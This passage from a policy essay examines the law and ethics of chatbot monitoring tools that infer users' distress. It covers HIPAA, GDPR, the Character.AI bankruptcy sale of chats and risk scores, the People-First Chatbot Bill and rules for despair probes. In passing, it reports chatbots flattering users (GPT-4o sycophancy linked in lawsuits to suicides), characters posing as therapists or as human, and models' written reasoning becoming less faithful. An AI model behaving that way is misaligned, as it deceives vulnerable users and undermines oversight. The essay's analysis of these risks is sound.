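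Washington's Act would probably also cover the note, because the Act covers inferred data. The developer could argue that detecting distress is necessary for the service the nurse requested. That argument is more plausible for a wellbeing app marketed as detecting when users are struggling than for a chatbot she uses to plan meals. The Act's exemption for preventing fraud, security incidents and illegal activity does not extend to depression.

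| Law | Is the note covered? | What the developer needs | Is a safety purpose enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Only if the developer handles it for a healthcare provider or insurer | Compliance with HIPAA's rules on use and disclosure | Yes, for disclosures needed to prevent a serious and imminent threat |
| FTC Act | Yes, as part of general consumer protection | Practices that match its promises and are not unfair | Not automatically, but it counts in the developer's favour |
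| Washington's Act | Probably | Opt-in consent, unless the note is necessary for a requested service | Not for self-harm in general |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Probably | Explicit consent or another listed exception | Not by itself |

Unlike the other laws in the table, HIPAA gives therapists a clear rule for when to break confidentiality and a duty to maintain it otherwise. The stricter laws that may apply to a chatbot were not written for crisis detection, so they could discourage a developer from showing a helpline and leave it unclear what a developer may do in an emergency.

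All of these laws apply differently depending on how the developer uses the note. Showing the nurse a helpline and then discarding the note is the easiest use to defend. Keeping it for later conversations, as ChatGPT does with its safety summaries, is harder to defend, and using it to sell her something would be the hardest. A developer needs a good reason to create the note and another for each new use.

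### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The report drew on leaked internal documents and prompts that the site had seen. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve its models. This work is separate from the review of chats flagged by a safety classifier, and contractors can read ordinary conversations in which nothing suggests danger.

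OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, who don't see usernames, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* highlights users' option to keep conversations out of training and promotes Privacy Filter, the company's tool for detecting personal information. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

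The work has a benefit. Documents seen by 404 Media show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. Reviewers may find it easier to spot a harmful reply to a lonely person in a real conversation than in an invented one.

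But a person can recognise someone from the content of a chat alone, as journalists did with material reviewed for Meta. Stored memories would add to what a reviewer could learn. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that about 65% of the ChatGPT memories he analysed recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. The remaining third or so were more revealing, and one such memory attached to a dull chat could expose a health problem that never came up in the chat.

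In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could help a company that sends contractors short, carefully cleaned extracts, but would help much less if it sends whole conversations about a user's job, family and illness. OpenAI can presumably link the original chats to accounts, so it would still need a legal basis for using any health data in them.

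Project Lily differs from the BetterHelp case because OpenAI discloses that people may review chats, and it uses them to improve the product instead of giving them to advertisers. A claim of deception would be harder to make. Despite the disclosure, someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI could get much better evidence of consent by asking users to donate particular chats. But donors might choose their least embarrassing ones, and reviewers would then see fewer of the conversations in which ChatGPT does the most harm.

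### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running and would otherwise close it. The filing made its chat histories part of an estate that the company wanted to sell for as much as possible.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the proposed sale of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The chats were linked to profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores that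 Character.AI had given the users it flagged.

Those scores are a clear example of secondary use. Whatever Character.AI created them for, they were now among the assets for sale. A buyer could use them to keep protecting vulnerable users, but also to find those users quickly among millions of accounts.

The attorneys general objected that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data or required it to honour deletion requests. The buyer could also resell the data. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions that protected users.

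Much of the legal argument concerns Character.AI's privacy policy. US bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal information that would break the policy a company gave its customers. Before approving such a sale, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on the sale's effects. The attorneys general quote the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Character.AI argues that the policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

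Both sides may be reading the policy accurately. Companies often promise not to sell data in the course of business while reserving the right to transfer it along with the business. Similarly, Washington's health data Act doesn't count such a transfer as a sale if the buyer complies with the Act. Few users would guess from a promise not to sell their information that their chats could be auctioned in a bankruptcy. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the conduct illegal and saying that bankruptcy should not be a way around consumer protection law.

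The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the company as lead bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examined the contract that the two companies signed in November. In it, Character.AI gave assurances about users' consent and the protection of minors, but these would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order that let the data move without anyone's further consent and imposed no obligations on the buyer that the buyer had not accepted.

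Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. It also said that the buyer had committed to maintaining the platform's safety and privacy standards. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

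Chiu and Foote's interviews showed that continuity matters to users. Excluding minors also meets one of the states' main demands, at least partly. But the exclusion depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18, and a 15-year-old who registered with a false birth date would look like an adult. The announcement doesn't explain what happens to chats that a 19-year-old user wrote at 16. The sale would still cover roughly 19 million adult accounts in the US, including those of people who confided in a "therapist".

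The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Stricter terms have a precedent in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, where the winning bidders agreed to new limits on the use of customers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). The court could make the buyer's privacy commitment enforceable by writing it into the order, if the buyer accepts. Character.AI could also delete the risk scores before the transfer, or move each account only after its owner agrees. Users don't need the scores to reopen their old chats, but without them the buyer would have to work out for itself which users might be in danger.

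## Proposed rules for monitoring tools

A bankruptcy court can limit what one buyer does with Character.AI's risk scores, but it can't decide when chatbot companies may create such scores. US campaign groups have drafted a law that would restrict their creation, and two Oxford academics have proposed a legal right that would apply to high-risk inferences of any kind. Neither proposal was written specifically for monitoring tools, the systems developers use to observe deployed models or their users.

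### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* is a model bill that the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote for legislators to adapt. The current version, from June 2026 (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), defines emotional profiling as processing data to "infer, classify, or designate emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities of a user". It would let a company do this only as far as necessary to fulfil a user's express request. For example, a company could track a user's mood for a month if the user asked it to, but it couldn't label the user lonely on its own initiative.

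The bill would also stop companies from selling chats or using them to choose or customise advertisements. Companies could train models on adults' chats only with those adults' consent, and couldn't train on minors' chats. They would usually have to delete chats within five years. Users could obtain the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences, so the nurse could see a stored note such as "possible depression". She could sue for $5,000 per violation of these rules, or for her actual losses if they were greater.

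The bill doesn't count processing chats for user safety as emotional profiling. Without this exemption, it could outlaw crisis detection. But the bill restricts the reuse of labels that companies create through emotional profiling, so it may not restrict the reuse of labels created for safety. The advertising ban may not apply to a distress score either, because the ban covers chat logs, and neither the user nor the chatbot wrote the score. The five-year limit also covers chat logs, so Anthropic's seven-year limit for scores on chats that break its usage policy might comply with it.

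Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, similarly warned that the first version of the bill might miss risks in the hidden steps between "inputs" and "outputs" because it focused on those two. Activations and probe scores are part of those hidden steps.

The bill would also require providers to infer some of their users' emotions. They would have to assess their chatbots for the risk of emotional dependence and publish information about the assessment every quarter. Signs of dependence include a user's distress at the prospect of losing access. An aggregate method such as Clio might be enough for the assessment, but software would still have to look for such signs in people's chats.

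Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July 2026. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), legislators in seven states had already introduced the model bill that year. The text of the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) is weaker than Fairplay's description, which says the bill prevents providers from profiling users' emotional vulnerabilities. The bill restricts how providers use a profile but not whether they create one, and the restriction covers only classifications of "personality or behavioral characteristic". A company could argue that "lonely" describes neither personality nor behavior. The federal bill does add a right for users to have their chats and personal data deleted on request.

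Both bills would require the government to get a warrant before compelling a company to hand over chats. These rules would not stop a company from voluntarily giving chats to the police, as OpenAI does when it thinks a user may harm others.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The model bill limits what companies may infer about users' emotions, and the federal bill limits how they may use such inferences, but neither requires the inferences to be accurate. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* proposed in 2019 that European data protection law require this. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice had given people some control over the data companies collect about them but very little over how companies evaluate that data. For example, in the Court's view, the right to correct personal data does not extend to the content of subjective assessments.

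The proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences". An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to do either. It would also qualify if it is hard to verify and a company uses it for an important decision. A score for despair would qualify on privacy grounds alone.

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for such inferences, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable before drawing them at scale. The company would not be the only judge of whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Germany's former rules for credit scoring similarly required scientifically sound methods and relevant data.

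People could then contest an inference by giving the company more information. The company would presumably correct an inference about a checkable fact, such as whether someone owns a home, but it could keep a prediction or an opinion. Emotional labels don't fit neatly into either category. A user who objects "I wasn't in despair, I was writing a song" knows their own feelings better than anyone else, but a company may have reason to doubt the denial, because some people hide suicidal thoughts.

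Lawyers disagree about how much of this right already exists. *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to misclassified emotions, while Wachter and Mittelstadt thought the principle seemed to cover only the data used to make an inference. The Court's later rulings on partners' names and pharmacy orders strengthened the protection of sensitive inferences, but they concerned whether information was sensitive, not whether an inference was good enough to act on.

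Restricting inferences also faces a philosophical objection. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that someone who waives privacy over a piece of information also waives it over anything inferred from it. On that view, a user who tells a chatbot about sleepless nights can't complain on privacy grounds if the company concludes that they are depressed. They could still object that the conclusion is wrong, or that the company told a relative.

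### What technical remedies miss

Engineers have tried to solve emotion AI's privacy problems without new legal rights. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical remedies. Of these, 39 described the input, such as face images or voice recordings, as sensitive. Only six considered the nature of the output, the inference about what someone feels. About a third treated privacy as data security.

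The most common remedy was federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Other papers used differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included, or trained models to ignore traits such as gender. A companion app could adopt all three and still infer that a user is in despair, because these methods are designed to protect other information and don't stop the software from inferring emotions.

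Only two papers describe ways to prevent the inference itself. One method adds noise to speech, and the other alters face images so that software can't detect the fleeting expressions people make when hiding a feeling. This approach would be hard to adapt to a chatbot, because changing a message enough to hide the user's emotion could also stop the model from understanding the message.

Chowdhary and colleagues accept that technical measures can address some privacy concerns but argue that developers should also treat inferences about emotions as sensitive. They suggest researchers could even refuse to design emotion AI. EPIC went further in comments to the Dutch data protection authority, arguing for a ban on emotion recognition "in all contexts". A ban that covered text could prevent crisis detection, which the model bill EPIC helped write would allow.

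### Ten rules for a monitoring tool

The table combines these proposals with developers' practices and the evidence on how detectors fail. The last column contains inferences from that evidence, which go beyond what the named sources propose.

| Rule | Who proposes or practises it | What the evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Name the purpose | Fabiano, from the GDPR; Wachter and Mittelstadt | Name a separate purpose for each action a flag can trigger |
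| Validate the tool on the people it monitors | Wachter and Mittelstadt require reliability in general | Test against users' own reports, in every language the service supports |
| Use the least revealing signal that works | Fabiano, from the GDPR | Apply this to labels and scores as well as to the data they come from |
| Separate checks on the model from user profiles | None of these sources | The whole rule, because emotion vectors respond to users as well as models |
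| Keep records briefly | Khatri; the model bill limits chat logs to five years | Set a much shorter limit for scores |
| Give notice | Khatri; Wachter and Mittelstadt | Explain what a flag can lead to |
| Have a person review a case before anyone outside is told | OpenAI, for Trusted Contact | Make this binding on all developers |
| Let users contest errors | Wachter and Mittelstadt | Let users object before an alert when time allows |
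| Forbid secondary use | The model bill, for advertising and sale | Extend the ban to labels created for safety |
| Allow outside audits | Wachter and Mittelstadt want outside scrutiny; Geist wants published standards and totals | Give auditors the tool's error rates |

To separate model checks from user profiles, developers would keep account numbers out of the logs of alarms like the one Anthropic has proposed. Staff could investigate why a model seemed desperate, but they couldn't search the logs for a particular user. They would need a documented reason and a second person's approval to link an entry back to an account.

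### One probe with two uses

The rules depend heavily on what happens after a monitoring tool flags a user. Suppose a companion app uses a probe to detect despair, and 1% of its 100,000 weekly users are in despair. If the probe flags 90% of those users and 5% of the others, it correctly flags 900 people and wrongly flags 4,950.

In one version of the app, a flag only prompts the chatbot to reply more gently. If that is the stated purpose, the app doesn't need the score after the chatbot replies. If the app discards the score immediately, nobody can sell or reuse it, and no person needs to review it. Users who find the gentler tone patronising can contest the inference by telling the chatbot to stop, as long as the app lets that instruction override the probe.

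The rule about the least revealing signal might prohibit the probe. The model already represents the user's emotions as it reads a message, and a developer can train it to respond kindly without calculating a score. The developer should have to show that the probe improves the replies, including those to the 4,950 people it flags by mistake. A softer reply isn't always better, since steering Claude towards "loving" also made it more sycophantic.

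In the other version, the app can alert a relative after a flag. This version is meant to find people in danger, but the probe detects despair, and someone grieving for a parent may be in despair without being suicidal. The app would fail Wachter and Mittelstadt's test of relevance unless its developer could show that the score predicts danger. A better design would use the probe only as a first filter and require another sign, such as a statement of intent, before alerting anyone.

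The developer would also have to reconsider the threshold. The table compares the original threshold with a higher one, at which the probe flags 70% of users in despair and 0.5% of other users. It assumes that human reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the mistaken ones.

| Weekly result | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose chats reviewers read | 5,850 | 1,195 |
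| Alerts about users in despair | 810 | 630 |
| Alerts about other users | about 248 | about 25 |
| Users in despair with no alert | 190 | 370 |

The higher threshold prevents about nine-tenths of the mistaken alerts and spares more than 4,600 people from having a stranger read their chats. It also misses 180 more people who are in despair. Validation can show this trade-off, but none of the ten rules determines which threshold is better.

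Contesting a mistaken alert afterwards does little good, because the relative can't forget it. The app should warn the user before sending an alert, as ChatGPT does with Trusted Contact, and pass any objection to the reviewer. An objection shouldn't automatically cancel the alert, since a person in danger may deny being in danger. But users should be able to decide in advance whether the app may contact anyone, and whom.

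The model bill could restrict a chatbot's gentler reply more than an alert to a relative. One clause bars a provider from using personal data other than the user's input to shape the chatbot's replies, unless this is necessary for an express request and the user consents. A despair score linked to a user is personal data under the bill, and the clause has no safety exemption, so it could stop the provider from using the score to make replies gentler. The clause wouldn't apply to the alert, which isn't a chatbot reply. The drafters probably didn't intend this result, since Winters and colleagues summarised the clause in the January version as covering data from outside chatbot interactions.

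### What the rules could cost

Separating model checks from user accounts could hide some of a model's failures. A chatbot might reinforce one person's delusion over several weeks without any single conversation looking alarming. Investigators would miss the pattern if they couldn't tell that the conversations involved the same user, or if the developer had deleted earlier records. This objection is stronger now that models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

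The rules would still let developers read activations in every chat, but would restrict how developers store the results and link them to users. To study changes over time, a developer could follow volunteers, as OpenAI and MIT did, or link chats with a random code that expires after a few weeks. Volunteers may not include the people in the most trouble, so the developer would still miss some failures.

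Safeguards can also delay help. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, advocates told The Logic (2026) that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. A review can protect privacy, but it takes time that someone in immediate danger may not have. The rules don't require the chatbot to wait, so it could immediately show a helpline or encourage the user to call someone. Only contact with other people would have to wait for a reviewer, and a developer could shorten that wait by employing enough reviewers.

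The Tumbler Ridge case also shows that a retention limit can be too short. OpenAI banned the user's first account about eight months before the attack. If it had deleted the account's records after 30 days, the police couldn't have obtained them from the company after the attack. A sensible rule would let a company keep records longer after banning someone over a threat, with strict limits on access.

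Researchers may worry that the rules would prevent them from building better detectors. Thirteen of the papers reviewed by Chowdhary and colleagues described privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough data, and some warned that small datasets make emotion AI less accurate or less representative. To leave room for exploratory work, Wachter and Mittelstadt would require justification only before a company uses an inference at scale. The model bill's definition of training similarly excludes tests for risks to users.

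However, "at scale" would need a firm limit. A pilot covering 1% of ChatGPT's assumed 800 million weekly users would involve 8 million people. A research exemption should depend on participants' consent or a fixed maximum number of people, not on a percentage of users.

Telling users about the monitoring could make it less accurate. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) found that workers manage the feelings they display (emotional labour) to keep their emotions private from emotion AI. Users of AI companions might likewise write more cheerfully than they feel. A developer should therefore retest the probe after announcing it, because results from people who didn't know about it may no longer apply.

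Secret monitoring would avoid this only until someone discovered it, as programmers discovered Claude Code's frustration filter. Users would then have to guess what else the company was measuring. A specific notice may also deter fewer people than a vague one. "We may adjust the tone of replies" gives users less to fear than "we monitor your wellbeing", which leaves them wondering whether the company might call the police.

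### Where the rules conflict

Validating a tool requires the kind of sensitive data that the other rules are meant to minimise. If the despair probe detects about 90% of cases, a developer would need around 140 users in despair to measure that rate to within about five percentage points. If 1% of users are in despair, the developer would have to ask about 14,000 randomly chosen users how they felt to find that many. Repeating this for each language would require thousands more people.

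Artificial conversations reduce the need for private data, but they can't replace a test on real users. When Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, developed probes to detect personal information for Rakuten, it had to train them on artificial data to avoid using real users' details. It then compared how well different methods worked on real data after this training. A developer of a despair probe could also train it on artificial chats, then test it on adults who agree to share their chats and report their feelings. The developer could recruit fewer participants by including more people who have recently been in distress, but would then need a separate sample of ordinary users to measure false positives.

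Deleting flagged chats quickly conflicts with users' right to contest errors. If the app deletes the evidence the next day, a user who learns of an alert a week later can't show that the reviewer misread a song lyric. Keeping every flagged chat for a year would solve that problem but create a large archive of people's worst moments. As a compromise, the deletion period could start when the app tells the user about the flag. The user would have 30 days to object, and the app would keep the relevant messages longer only while someone considers the objection. The app could immediately delete scores that never led to any action, keeping only a count for the auditors.
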